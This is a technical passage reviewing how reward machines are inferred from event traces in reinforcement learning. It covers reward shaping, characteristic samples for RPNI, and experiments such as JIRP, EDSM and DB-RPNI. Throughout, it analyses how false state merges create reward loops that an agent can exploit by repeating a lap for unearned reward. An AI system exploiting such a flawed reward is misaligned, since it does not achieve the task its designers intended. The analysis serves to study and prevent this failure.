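If the agent returns to its starting state after L steps, this total is −(1 − γ^L)Φ(s₀). Dividing by 1 − γ^L gives the discounted shaping reward for repeating the lap forever, which is −Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, every other policy that starts in s₀ also receives −Φ(s₀) from shaping, so shaping gives no advantage to looping.

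With γ = 1, the extra rewards on each lap add up to zero. The theorem then also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state and that the potential there is zero.

*LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, defines the shaping potential over the states of a reward machine. In its example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and taking it to an office, with γ = 0.9. The potential is −0.9 at the start, −1.0 once the agent has the coffee, and 0 at the end. An agent that stays in the first machine state receives 0.09 at every step without making progress, for a discounted total of 0.9 if it stays forever. But shaping also raises the value of fetching and delivering the coffee by 0.9, from 0.9 to 1.8 if each part takes one step, so delivering is still better than staying by the same amount as before.

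Shaping rewards cancel over a loop even if the machine is wrong. If a false merge sends the machine from "finished" back to "not started", the potential also returns to its old value, so the agent gains nothing from shaping over the loop. This matters because designers use shaping with learned machines. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) gives machine states a higher potential the closer they are to the accepting state, where the task is complete. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same design. Both papers compute the potential from the agent's beliefs about the machine's state, because the agent is unsure which state the machine is in.

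However, potential-based shaping doesn't remove a false reward that the machine itself gives. It subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the value of looping and the value of finishing, so in the example with the bonus, looping is still worth about 25 more than finishing. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the agent's original reward, but here that reward is wrong.

Shaping may even help the agent find the loop. Klassen points out that setting each state's potential to its optimal value would make learning easy. Camacho and colleagues estimate these values from the machine alone, treating its events as actions the agent can choose freely, and use their negatives as potentials. For the two-state machine learned from kd and d, this calculation with γ = 0.99 gives 49.75 for A and 50.25 for B, and nearly all of this value comes from repeating the loop. If these values were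 used directly as potentials, as Klassen suggests, shaping would guide the agent towards the loop.

### Bonuses for each new stage

A simpler way to guide an agent is to give it a bonus whenever it makes progress. In Klassen's example, each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth earns 1 every two steps without limit. With potentials that rise by 3 from one position to the next, the step back would also lose the 3, and the two steps together would give −2, as in the original task.

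A bonus for each new stage would be safe with a correct machine for the key-and-door task, because the agent never returns to an earlier stage after finishing. Suppose instead that a false merge has produced the two-state machine, and the designer adds 0.5 whenever it moves from A to B. The agent still gets its main reward from the environment, which correctly gives nothing on a second lap. But the machine returns to A after every rewarded d, so the agent can collect the bonus again with each new key. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses total 25.1, compared with 0.99 for the real task.

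With potentials of 0 for A and 0.5 for B, the agent would gain 0.495 for picking up the key and lose 0.5 when the machine returned to A one step later, and the two would cancel exactly after discounting.

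## Which observations rule out a false merge

The machines in the key-and-door example were wrong because the traces recorded too little of what happens after the agent finishes the task. Seven traces of at most five events each are enough to prevent every false merge in that task. They form a characteristic sample, a set of traces from which RPNI provably recovers the true machine.

### The characteristic sample

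The traces in a characteristic sample must exercise every transition of the true machine, and for each transition they must exclude every wrong target. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, give a procedure for building such a sample. They define it for machines that attach outputs to states, but it carries over to reward machines:

1. For each stage, find the shortest history that reaches it.
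2. Extend each of these histories by every possible event. Together, the extended histories cover all the transitions.
3. Compare each extended history with the shortest history of every stage that it doesn't reach. Find the shortest distinguishing continuation for the two, and record what it earns after both.

One of their examples shows why the third step is necessary. Five traces exercise every transition of a small machine, but two of its states have the same output, and no trace contains the continuation that distinguishes them. Their merging algorithm returns the wrong machine. When they extend four of the five traces by one event each, the algorithm returns the correct machine.

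A characteristic sample remains characteristic when more traces from the same task are added. It needn't be large, since the procedure for constructing it needs at most (nm + 1)(n + 1) traces for a machine with n states and m events. But the procedure takes the true machine as input. A developer who has only traces can't tell whether they form a characteristic sample, because traces that never separate two stages fit a task without that distinction equally well.

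### Seven traces for the key-and-door task

In the key-and-door task, the shortest history that reaches each stage is the empty one for "not started", k for "has key" and kd for "finished". Extending these by one event gives k, d, kk, kd, kdk and kdd. The continuation d separates "has key" from the other two stages, and k followed by d separates "not started" from "finished". The procedure gives seven traces after dropping any that is the beginning of a longer one, well below the limit of 28.

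| Trace | Rewards | Merges it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| dd | 0, 0 | the state after d with "has key" |
| dkd | 0, 0, 1 | the state after d with "finished" |
| kkd | 0, 0, 1 | the state after kk with "not started" or "finished" |
| kdkd | 0, 1, 0, 0 | the state after kd with "not started"; the state after kdk with "has key" |
| kdkkd | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | the state after kdk with "not started" |
| kddkd | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | the state after kdd with "not started"; the state after kd with "has key" |
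| kddd | 0, 1, 0, 0 | the state after kdd with "has key" |

Each block needs a second trace for comparison, which the other traces in the table supply. For example, some begin with d and others with kd, and this difference also keeps the state after k separate from the start state.

The prefix tree for these traces has 17 states, and RPNI reduces it to the correct three. The state after k conflicts with the start, and the state after kd conflicts with both of them, so each becomes a core state. Each of the other fringe states is compatible with only the correct core state, so the order of merges no longer matters. In the earlier runs, two alternative orders merged the state after d with "has key" or with "finished". The traces dd and dkd now prevent this. The true machine is also the only one with three or fewer states that fits the traces, so a SAT solver would find it too.

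With the original merge order, RPNI can manage with only the four traces d, kkd, kdkkd and kddkd. One trace can block several merges because folding extends the comparison to later steps in the trace. For example, kdkkd also blocks the merge of the state after kd with the start. That merge would make the second k of the lap an extra key in "has key", where the next d gives a reward of 1, but the reward in the trace is 0.

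The smaller sample doesn't determine where one transition leads, because no trace continues after an early d. RPNI points that transition back to the start state only because it tries that state first. A SAT solver could choose any of the three states, and one of those choices lets the agent skip the key.

An agent that acts at random easily produces the seven traces if its episodes are long enough. If k and d are equally likely at every step, the probability that a hundred five-event traces include all seven as prefixes is about 0.91. With two hundred traces, it is above 0.99.

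### Records that stop at success

Four of the seven traces, kdkd, kdkkd, kddkd and kddd, continue after the agent has received the reward. If every recording stops at that moment, no amount of data can contain them. The developer is left with dd, dkd, kkd and the shortened trace kd. From these, RPNI learns a machine with two states:

| State | k | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| B | B, 0 | A, 1 |

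This machine gives the right reward for every history up to and including the first success, so no number of additional traces of the same kind can rule it out.

The error is harmless if episodes also end at success when the automaton is used. If a later episode continues past success, the agent can repeat the loop of k and d from the earlier two-state machine learned from kd and d. Demonstrations that end at success also don't show what happens afterward.

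A developer can close the gap by recording for a while after success. In this task, three more events are enough if some traces continue with k, k, d and others with d, k, d or d, d. Alternatively, the developer can make the rewarded transition lead to a terminal state, so that later episodes end there too. This needs no extra data, but it works only if the task is over at that point. If an agent has to lock the door again afterwards, for example, recordings that stop at the reward omit that part of the task.

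### Histories that the environment rules out

An environment can also make histories impossible in the middle of an episode. Xu and colleagues call a history attainable if each of its steps has a positive probability. They prove only that the learned machine converges to one that agrees with the true machine on attainable histories. In one of their experiments, a simulated car must stop at intersections when on an ordinary road and keep going when on a priority road. The learned machine differs from the true one, but the two give the same rewards for everything the car can do.

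Such differences do no harm as long as the environment stays the same. But a machine can lose a prerequisite this way. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which an agent needs a key to enter a locked room and earns a reward for sitting on a sofa elsewhere only after visiting that room. The smallest machine that predicts the reward has two states, for before and after the visit, and doesn't track the key. If somebody later leaves the room unlocked, this machine rewards an agent that never fetched the key. Traces recorded while the room was locked can't show whether the designer would have wanted that.

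A time limit also restricts which histories an agent can produce. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate how long an episode must be for their guarantee to hold. If two machines disagree on some attainable history, they also disagree on one that isn't too long. For an environment with M states and a true machine with A states, episodes of

2^(M+1) (A + 1) − 1

steps are long enough. With ten environment states and three machine states, this comes to 8,191 steps. For the grid of 9 × 12 cells in another of their experiments, it is more than 10³³ steps if each cell is one state. They used episodes of 1,000 steps there, and the agent still reached an optimal policy, so the formula covers the worst case and doesn't say much about how long an episode should be in practice.

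The exponential factor comes from keeping track of which event sequences the environment permits. If it permits all of them, as in the key-and-door task, the same argument gives a much lower limit. Two three-state machines that behave differently must then do so on some sequence of at most seven events. A developer who knew only that the task has at most three stages could record all 128 sequences of seven events, and the smallest machine that fits them would be the true one. This soon becomes impractical for larger tasks. With ten kinds of event and up to ten stages, the sequences would need to be 21 events long, and there are 10²¹ of them.

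Xu and colleagues don't need exhaustive recording, because their agent keeps looking for counterexamples. The true machine fits every sample, so the smallest machine that fits is never larger than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current one, so the program must eventually stop replacing them. If the last machine were still wrong on an attainable history, an agent with long enough episodes would almost surely eventually find a counterexample. The argument depends on always finding a smallest machine, so the guarantee fails for the version that uses RPNI.

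### The conditions for DB-RPNI

Wu and colleagues give a guarantee for state merging itself. Their algorithm, DB-RPNI, learns machines with two kinds of input. An observation together with an action produces a reward but leaves the machine's state unchanged, whereas an event changes the state but produces no reward. They prove that the algorithm returns the smallest correct machine if the sample meets three conditions:

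- **State coverage:** the recorded histories reach every state of the true machine.
- **Transition coverage:** every transition occurs in some trace.
- **Conflict convergence:** whenever two recorded histories lead to different states, the sample contains a conflict between them.

The paper defines a conflict as evidence that the two states produce different outputs for the same input. Taken literally, this covers only the next reward. In the key-and-door task, "not started" and "finished" both give a reward of 0 on the next step, whatever the input, so they never conflict. No sample of any size can then meet the third condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to the task.

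The same is true of any task with several unrewarded phases before its only reward. Wu and colleagues tested DB-RPNI on such a task with five phases and report that it found the correct automaton, although the early phases can't conflict under their definition.

The algorithm succeeds because, like RPNI, it also checks the pairs of states that folding would join. It can therefore use a trace such as kdkd, where the state reached by finishing the task differs from the start state only on the second event that follows. A definition of conflict would match the algorithm if it allowed distinguishing continuations of any length.

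Even with this wider definition, the third condition would be stricter than necessary. It applies to every pair of recorded histories that lead to different states, including histories at the end of a trace. In the seven-trace sample, nothing follows kddkd, so the sample contains no evidence that the state it leads to differs from the start state. RPNI still learns the right machine, because the earlier merges have already placed that state in "finished" by the time RPNI reaches it. The definition of a characteristic sample avoids this by requiring evidence only about the shortest histories and their one-event extensions.

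Wu and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In practice, they write, the sample needs only enough evidence "to prevent incorrect state merges", which is much easier to achieve than full conflict convergence. The sample of four traces supports this. But a developer can't use this standard to check a sample, because the evidence required depends on the true machine and the order of merges.

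### Hardness and missing evidence

Gold's hardness result is about deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a given set of traces, which is a different problem. Textbooks and papers usually cite the result for automata that accept or reject strings, but Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, which include reward machines. They found problems in published adaptations of his proof and gave a correct one for accept-or-reject automata with two symbols.

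Dumitru and colleagues describe a simple construction, due to Zhang, that shows why finding the smallest machine is hard. It starts with a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and turns each point and each line into an event. For each line, the sample contains two sequences, one for each endpoint, in which the point's event is followed by the line's event. One sequence has a positive result and the other a negative result. The events for two connected points must therefore lead to different states, while those for unconnected points can lead to the same state. Finding the smallest machine then means colouring the points with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two points of the same colour, a well-known hard problem.

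Dumitru and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is within any polynomial factor of the smallest, even when inputs and outputs each have only two values. Their proof covers samples with several runs, and the question is still open for a single run.

These results concern the time needed to find a small machine that fits the sample. A faster algorithm doesn't prevent a false merge if the sample lacks the evidence to rule it out. Finding the smallest machine for kd and d takes a few minutes by hand, but that machine is wrong. In the worked example, the sample gives a program no evidence for choosing among the 18 three-state machines, no matter how much computing power the program has.

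Finding a smallest machine is hard in general, but Dumitru and colleagues note that merging algorithms such as RPNI find it in polynomial time if the sample of traces is characteristic.

A program can at least report which of its predictions go beyond the record. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) applies RPNI to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Its method, MELA, checks the merged machine's results against the prefix tree to separate those the original traces support from those that only merging produced. For the machine learned from kd and d, this check would show that the record supports the reward on the first lap but contains no second lap. It wouldn't show whether the second reward is wrong, since the coffee machine would get the same warning.

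### Choosing which evidence to collect

A program can query for the traces it needs instead of waiting for them to appear. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts L*, an algorithm that learns by making two kinds of query. A membership query requests the rewards for a particular sequence of events, and an equivalence query checks whether the current machine is correct. The agent answers both by acting in the environment.

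For the key-and-door task, such a program could request k, d, k, d directly, but the agent must be able to carry out the request. In this method, a history is attainable only if it fits within one episode, so if the episode ends at success, queries can't show what happens afterward.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer a reward machine from an expert's behaviour without observing rewards or events. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver searches for a machine, and a way of sorting places into events, that satisfy this constraint for every such pair of histories. The rewards come from a separate step.

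This requires a great deal of other information. The program needs to know the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities, and it needs an upper limit u on the number of machine states. It also needs the probabilities with which the expert chooses each action after every possible history of places up to a certain length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

S × u²

is always enough, where S is the number of environment states. Beyond that, longer histories add no further constraints. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with at most four states, the limit is 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so no program could collect them all up to that limit.

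In the experiments, histories of nine steps were enough. For the task of patrolling four rooms in order, the data at that length contained 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states. The active version of the method starts with shorter histories and finds a set of machines that fit them. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same state and the other half to different states. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the program can discard every machine that sends them to the same state. On the patrol task, this version needed about 10,300 histories and 292,000 pairs, and took half as long. In its larger setting, it recovered the true structure in 96.6% of 30 trials by a length of 13 steps. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidate machines.

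Both tasks in the experiments repeat forever, so the results don't show whether the method can separate a finished task from one that hasn't started. In theory, it could do so more easily than a method based on rewards. The modelled expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. After finishing the key-and-door task, it can get no more reward and would choose all actions equally often, whereas at the start it would favour moves towards the key. Its action probabilities at a single step could therefore reveal a difference that takes two events to appear in the rewards. But the method would need those probabilities after success, and recordings that stop at success don't contain them.

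The result also holds only for the environment that supplied the data. Shehab and colleagues look for a machine that would lead an optimal agent to behave as the expert does there, and more than one machine may do this. They also assume that the program is given the expert's exact action probabilities. In practice, it would have to estimate them from a limited number of recordings, and they leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

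## Experiments with agents that learn the automaton while acting

An agent that learns the automaton while acting can collect missing evidence itself. It starts with a crude automaton, uses it as memory, and replaces it when the rewards it receives contradict it. In the experiments below, the environment always gives the true reward, so the agent gets no reward for a second lap of a false loop. But several of the learning algorithms also use the learned automaton's rewards, so a false loop can still affect what the agent learns.

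### How a false reward enters the estimates

The method of Xu and colleagues, called JIRP, alternates between learning to act and inferring a new reward machine. It builds on QRM, which updates the value estimates for every machine state after each step. For the state v that the machine is in, the update uses the reward r that the environment gave. No such reward exists for the other states, so for each of them the update uses the output of the current machine. After event e, the estimates move towards

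r + γ max q(v′, s′, a′) for the state v that the machine is in, and

σ(w, e) + γ max q(w′, s′, a′) for every other state w.

Here v′ and w′ are the machine states that e leads to, s′ is the new state of the environment, and the maximum is over the next action a′.

The two-state machine learned from kd and d shows the effect. Its state B gives a reward of 1 for d and leads back to A. Suppose an agent opens the door ten times from B and earns a reward only the first time. It also opens the door five times from A, without fetching a new key. The real rewards from B average 0.1. But each opening from A also updates the estimate for B with a reward of 1 that the environment never gave, which raises the average to 0.4. At γ = 0.99, repeating k and d forever then seems to be worth about 20, compared with about 5 with real rewards alone.

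The 5 is also an error, because further laps earn no reward once the task is finished. The merge causes this error by putting the agent in the same state B on every lap, so the agent's estimate mixes the one real reward with the nine zeros. The error shrinks as the agent does more laps, but the imaginary rewards continue for as long as the program keeps the machine.

Gaon and Brafman learn automata that accept a history if it has just earned the reward. One of their agents uses R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and plans in it. Once the agent has an automaton, its model gives the history-dependent reward wherever the automaton accepts. In the model, a false loop through an accepting state therefore gives the reward on every pass, and the planner includes all of these rewards in the loop's value. With the discount factor of 0.999999 from their robot experiments, a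 reward of 1 every three steps would be worth about 333,000 to a planner that ignores the end of the trial. The learned reward drives the policy until the program next learns an automaton, so the agent meets one of the four conditions for an exploit.

The other agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. Each time it learns a new automaton, the agent sets these estimates to zero, except at accepting states, where they start at a favourable value. It then replays its stored traces with the rewards it actually received. Replay adds no false reward, but an accepting state that the agent has never visited keeps its favourable value until the agent goes there.

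A designer can avoid these errors by using the machine only as memory. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues tested this in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, on agents that see only the room they are in. One version learns from the environment's rewards alone. The other also shares each experience among the machine states, as QRM does. The sharing version learned faster but was less stable, and in one of the three tasks it ended with a considerably better policy. They believe this is because sharing carries rare rewards back to earlier states faster. They also warn that sharing can bias the estimates, since an experience that is possible in one machine state may be impossible in another. Their program therefore skips updates that the machine rules out.

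### Why a false loop exposes itself

The agent tends to follow a false loop, which usually leads to the loop's removal. If the estimates predict a reward for going around a second time, the agent tries it and gets no reward. The program then has a counterexample, such as kdkd in the key-and-door task.

If a machine instead gives too little reward for some history, the agent has no reason to produce that history and will find the error only through random exploration. For example, an agent whose machine wrongly ends the task after an early visit to the door learns to fetch the key first and may never discover the mistake. Learning while acting should therefore remove false loops faster than it corrects missing rewards.

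In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) saw early errors corrected in this way. Their program uses integer programming, a general optimisation method, to search for a smallest machine. It adds a trace to its sample only when the trace contradicts the current machine, and it resets the agent's estimates after every change. They ran it ten times on each of four tasks in a simulated office, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four rooms. Performance varied widely during the first 20,000 episodes, which they attribute to the program picking out the wrong patterns. They write that these early machines were "easily testable" by the agent because they were so poor. The final samples were small, averaging between 4 and 44 traces depending on the task, and the agent learned to perform optimally in all four tasks.

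This is only partial evidence about false reward loops. Hyde and Santos don't say what was wrong with the early machines. Their program also never lets a machine return to a state it has left, so any false loop had to be a self-loop, not one of the longer loops from the key-and-door example.

The agent also missed some errors in the learned machines. One task was to bring both coffee and mail to the office, in either order. The agent sometimes settled on one order and stopped trying the other, so the program never added the states for it. The learned machines averaged 3.2 states, fewer than the true machine. The agent still performed optimally, but such a machine can be wrong about histories the agent no longer produces.

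*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a similar problem, in which an agent that learns while acting may record successes along only one path and miss the unfinished attempts and dead ends that the program needs. The paper's remedy is to add traces sampled from the machine learned so far. If that machine contains a false loop, the sampled traces could count as evidence for the loop.

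A false loop can also be detected only if episodes are long enough for the agent to earn the reward and then complete another lap. If earning the reward takes 50 steps, another lap takes 20 and episodes last 60, no trace can show that the second reward is missing. The loop is harmless in these episodes, but it stays in the machine, which someone may later use as the reward in longer episodes.

The program must also treat a missing reward as a reason to relearn. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues for partially observable environments instead looks for a new machine only when the agent observes an event that no earlier trace contains in the same situation. If a second lap produces familiar events but no reward, the program keeps the machine. Their agent can cope because it uses the machine only as memory and learns from the environment's rewards, but the false loop could remain in the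 machine indefinitely.

Noisy rewards make the test weaker. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), each transition has an estimated mean reward and a tolerance ε, and a trace contradicts the machine only if a reward differs from the mean by more than ε. The program first tries to fit a counterexample by shifting the means, and looks for a different structure only if this fails. Suppose a transition gives 1 on the first lap and 0 on the second. If ε is 0.5 or more, a mean of 0.5 fits both rewards and the loop stays in the machine. A false loop therefore forces a change of structure only if the missing reward is more than 2ε.

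### Joint inference in three simulated worlds

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on the car that must obey right-of-way rules, on four errands in an office, and on four crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft. They averaged the results over ten runs. They compared JIRP with ordinary Q-learning that had a memory bit for each kind of event, recording whether that event had happened, and with hierarchical learning, in which one part of the agent chooses subtasks and another carries them out.

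| | Car | Office | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Episodes between relearnings | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Steps between relearnings | 10,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| JIRP reaches an optimal policy within | 100,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 400,000 steps |
| Comparison methods | near zero after 2 million steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

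Some of these tasks make false merges easy because the same event occurs in more than one stage. To build a bridge, the agent has to get wood, get iron, get wood again and then use a factory. A memory bit for wood can't distinguish the first trip from the second, which may be one reason ordinary Q-learning did poorly. A reward machine can distinguish them only if the program keeps the two stages separate. JIRP's good results suggest that harmful merges of this kind didn't last.

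The experiments used RPNI to save time, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to these runs. Xu and colleagues say the policies usually still converge in practice.

Even with RPNI, the agent must eventually run out of counterexamples. A fixed episode length and a finite number of possible events allow only finitely many traces, and each counterexample is a new trace that every later machine has to fit. But with RPNI the agent loses any assurance about longer episodes, because the learned machine can be larger than the true one, and the episode length needed to tell two machines apart grows with the size of both. The process could also take extremely long, since even two kinds of event give 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 events.

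JIRP adds counterexamples in batches, as the table shows, because inferring a new machine after every one would be slow. If episodes run to their full length, as in the published pseudocode, the agent can spend up to 30,000 steps in the office using a machine that a trace has already contradicted, while false rewards continue to enter its estimates.

Relearning in batches also has an advantage, because one batch can rule out several wrong merges. In the key-and-door example, the program relearned after each new trace and went through four wrong machines. An agent that collects the traces d, kdkd and kdd before relearning would skip two of those machines. The office agent relearned every 30,000 steps, so its machine could change at most five times before the agent reached the optimal policy.

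JIRP discards every trace that agrees with the current machine. Suppose the first machine gives no reward for anything. An agent that visits the door without a key gets no reward, as the machine predicts, so JIRP discards the trace. Later the agent fetches the key, opens the door and gets a reward, which contradicts the machine. From this trace alone, JIRP infers a one-state machine that rewards every visit to the door, although the agent has already made an unrewarded visit. The agent has to make another unrewarded visit before JIRP can correct the machine. This delays learning, but no evidence is permanently lost, because the agent can produce the trace again and JIRP never discards a counterexample.

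When the machine changes, JIRP keeps the estimates for a state only if the new machine has a state that gives the same rewards for every sequence of events. Estimates inflated by a false loop therefore carry over only if the new machine still contains that loop.

### A bandit and a cleaning robot

Gaon and Brafman compared EDSM with L*, the algorithm that queries the traces it needs, and combined each with both Q-learning and R-max. They proved that the versions with L* converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps exploring, but have no such proof for EDSM. In their implementation, the agent gives up on a queried trace after a fixed number of failed attempts and records it as unrewarded. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, which can make the agent miss a real reward but can't by itself add a false one.

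The simpler task is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms. The reward depends on the recent sequence of choices, for example arm 1 four times and then arm 3. Training lasted 4 million steps, in episodes of 20 steps. L* did much better than EDSM because an agent can produce any requested sequence by choosing those arms. EDSM also found the correct automaton eventually, but often only after learning several with too many states or incorrect rewards, and the agent earned less while using those.

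The description doesn't limit these rewards to one per episode, so the correct automaton itself probably contains a rewarding cycle. A false merge could still let the agent skip a step in the sequence, but this task provides little evidence about rewards that a learned automaton wrongly repeats.

The second task uses a 5 × 5 grid with two stains, two pieces of fruit and a basket. The robot can move, clean, pick up fruit and put it in the basket. Moves go astray 40% of the time, and the other actions fail equally often. Every move and every illegal action carries a penalty of 1. A trial ends when the robot has cleaned both stains and put both pieces of fruit in the basket, or after 60 steps. Gaon and Brafman tried four reward schemes. Each experiment ran for 25 million steps, and they averaged the results over 11 runs.

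| Reward for | EDSM | L* |
|---|---|---|
| every pick after cleaning both stains | finds the optimal policy with R-max, but more slowly than with the true automaton | little progress with R-max |
| only the first pick after cleaning, three steps late | optimal after about 3 million steps with Q-learning, gradual improvement with R-max | fails with R-max, poor with Q-learning |
| a pick straight after two moves to the right | stuck on a policy that earns one reward | optimal after about 10 million steps |
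| the first and third schemes together | two rewards with R-max, one with Q-learning | two rewards with R-max, half of the rewards with Q-learning |

L* performed poorly with the first two schemes because the robot could rarely produce the traces that L* queried. The resulting automata were large and fitted only the particular map.

In the first scheme, every pick earns a reward, so the stages before and after the first pick can be the same, and merging them is correct. In the second, only the first pick earns a reward, so the same merge creates a false loop in which later picks are rewarded too. EDSM did well on this second scheme, which is therefore close to the key-and-door task.

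It isn't a strong test, though. The second scheme also delays the reward, so the two schemes differ in more than the number of rewarded picks. With only two fruits, a false merge could make the automaton predict just one extra reward, unless the robot can take fruit back out of the basket. A false reward for the second pick would also hardly change what the robot does, because it already has a reason to pick up the second fruit. Each further move reduces its reward by 1, and the trial ends early once both fruits are in the basket.

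The robot can also see where the fruits are and which ones it is holding, so its estimates for the first and second pick stay separate even if the automaton merges the two stages. An agent in the key-and-door task can keep its estimates separate in this way only if its observations show that it has already opened the door.

### Shortened and discarded traces

Gaon and Brafman had to limit the data to get the robot's automata to converge. Because long traces produced automata that were too large, Gaon and Brafman gradually reduced the maximum trace length towards that of the shortest rewarded trace. They also kept only the latest 1,000 unrewarded traces. If an automaton still had more than 20 states, the program halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and tried again, up to 20 times.

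These limits first remove the evidence that rewards don't repeat. If the shortest rewarded trace has m events and the program cuts every trace to m events, no trace can show what happens after a reward, because no reward comes before the mth event. In the key-and-door task, m is 2. From all four two-event traces (kk, kd, dk and dd), RPNI again learns a machine that rewards every repetition of kd. Gaon and Brafman moved their limit towards m and may not have reached it, but each reduction removes more of what happened after the first reward.

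The cap on unrewarded traces could instead let a false loop return after the program has corrected it. A trace such as kdkd, which shows that the second lap earns nothing, counts as unrewarded in an automaton that only accepts or rejects. So does almost every beginning of a longer trace. If the program stores each beginning separately, a full trial of 60 steps adds up to 60 unrewarded traces, and 17 such trials are enough to replace the whole store. The experiment ran for more than 400,000 trials, so the program could lose the evidence against a loop and make the same merge again. This can't happen in JIRP, because every new machine has to fit all the earlier counterexamples.

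The limit of 20 states is also a problem, because a sample with more evidence against merges tends to produce a larger automaton. Cutting the traces whenever the automaton gets too large can remove evidence that the program needs. Gaon and Brafman cut them because very large automata generalize badly, and EDSM still reached good policies under two of the four schemes. But these results don't show how EDSM would do with complete traces.

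The agent's success also affects what data it collects. Gaon and Brafman note that once Q-learning has found a reward, it tends to repeat the same path, which leaves the automaton learner with little variety in its data. The robot's unreliable movements help by pushing it onto other paths. Gaon and Brafman suggest directing exploration towards traces that would help EDSM choose between merges, but they didn't test this.

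### DB-RPNI's run times and machine sizes

Wu and colleagues separate learning the automata from learning to act. An agent that moves at random records the traces, DB-RPNI infers the automata once, and a Q-learning agent then uses them as memory. The Q-learning agent's experience never changes the automata, so it can't correct a false loop. The recorded traces must already contain the evidence that rules out such loops, as the conditions for DB-RPNI require.

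DB-RPNI's main advantage is speed. Wu and colleagues compared it with the integer-programming method of Hyde and Santos and with one based on hidden Markov models, which infer hidden states from probabilities. On a 3 × 3 grid with three task phases, DB-RPNI took 1.3 seconds, against 5.3 and 104 seconds for the other two. On a 4 × 4 grid with four phases, it took 3.9 seconds, while the others needed more than 5,000 seconds. On a 5 × 5 grid with five phases, it processed 6,000 traces in 56 seconds, and the others timed out. A program this fast could relearn after every counterexample instead of waiting for a batch, although Wu and colleagues didn't test it that way.

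Another experiment used a randomly generated task on a 25 × 25 grid, with 1,000 or 10,000 traces of about 225 steps each. In this task, the agent's history affects both where it can go and the rewards it receives. The program therefore infers a second automaton, called a transition machine, which predicts the next observation. The program adds this machine's state to each observation before inferring the reward machine.

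| Version of the program | Reward machine states, 1,000 traces | Reward machine states, 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 2 | 2 |
| without the transition machine's state | 218 | 15 |

The complete program took about 7 minutes with the smaller sample and 70 with the larger one. Without the transition machine's state, a blocked passage can look like a change in the reward, and the program adds states to explain it. The smaller sample produced a much larger machine, possibly also because early wrong merges made later correct ones impossible, as in the shortened coffee record.

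The true reward machine in this task had three states, but the inferred one has two in the paper's table and three in the text. One of the three true states is probably a terminal state where recording stops, so DB-RPNI could merge it with an earlier state. As in the key-and-door task, this would be harmless as long as every later episode also ends at the terminal state.

The Q-learning agent converged to the optimal policy with these automata. But it received its rewards from the environment, so a false reward in an automaton couldn't have misled it. Wu and colleagues had also designed the true reward machine so that every cycle has a negative total, to prevent endless reward. The automata were therefore good enough as memory, but the experiment didn't test whether their rewards would have been safe to optimise.

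### What the measurements leave out

These papers measure the agents' reward, the programs' running time and the size of the machines. None reports how often a learned machine contained a false reward loop, or how long such a loop lasted.

An agent can earn high reward with an incorrect automaton. Gaon and Brafman's robot, using Q-learning with a reward for every pick, did better with the automata EDSM learned than with the true one. The learned automata partly encoded where the objects lay on that map, which helped the agent there but had nothing to do with the task. Low reward can also have causes other than a false loop. The poor early results that Hyde and Santos report could have come from false loops, missing rewards or estimates that the agent had just reset.

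Toro Icarte and colleagues come closest to counting correct machines. They say that their search found "perfect" machines in most of its runs. A perfect machine stores enough information to predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. But this definition doesn't constrain the machine's own rewards, which the program estimates separately. In one of their tasks, the agent earns a reward each time it eats a cookie, and eating a cookie is itself an event, so a machine can give the right reward in every state even if it has merged the wrong states.

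Xu and colleagues show the last machine from a run of each task, but not the earlier machines that counterexamples ruled out. If counterexamples exposed false loops as expected, the loops would have been in those earlier machines.

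## Automata learned from demonstrations and then used as the reward

The agents in those experiments could correct a false loop because the environment gave the true reward, so a second lap that earned nothing showed that the machine was wrong. A developer who teaches a task by demonstration often has no such reward, and the learned machine's outputs are then the only reward the agent gets. If the machine contains a false loop, the agent receives a reward on every lap and gets no evidence of the error.

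### From one demonstration to a trained agent

The process usually has four steps:

1. An expert performs the task, and a program records the events.
2. The program infers an automaton from the recordings.
3. The developer or a second program attaches rewards to the transitions. With state merging, the rewards go onto the recordings first, for example 1 for the last event of each demonstration and 0 for the rest.
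4. An agent trains in the product, using the automaton as both memory and reward.

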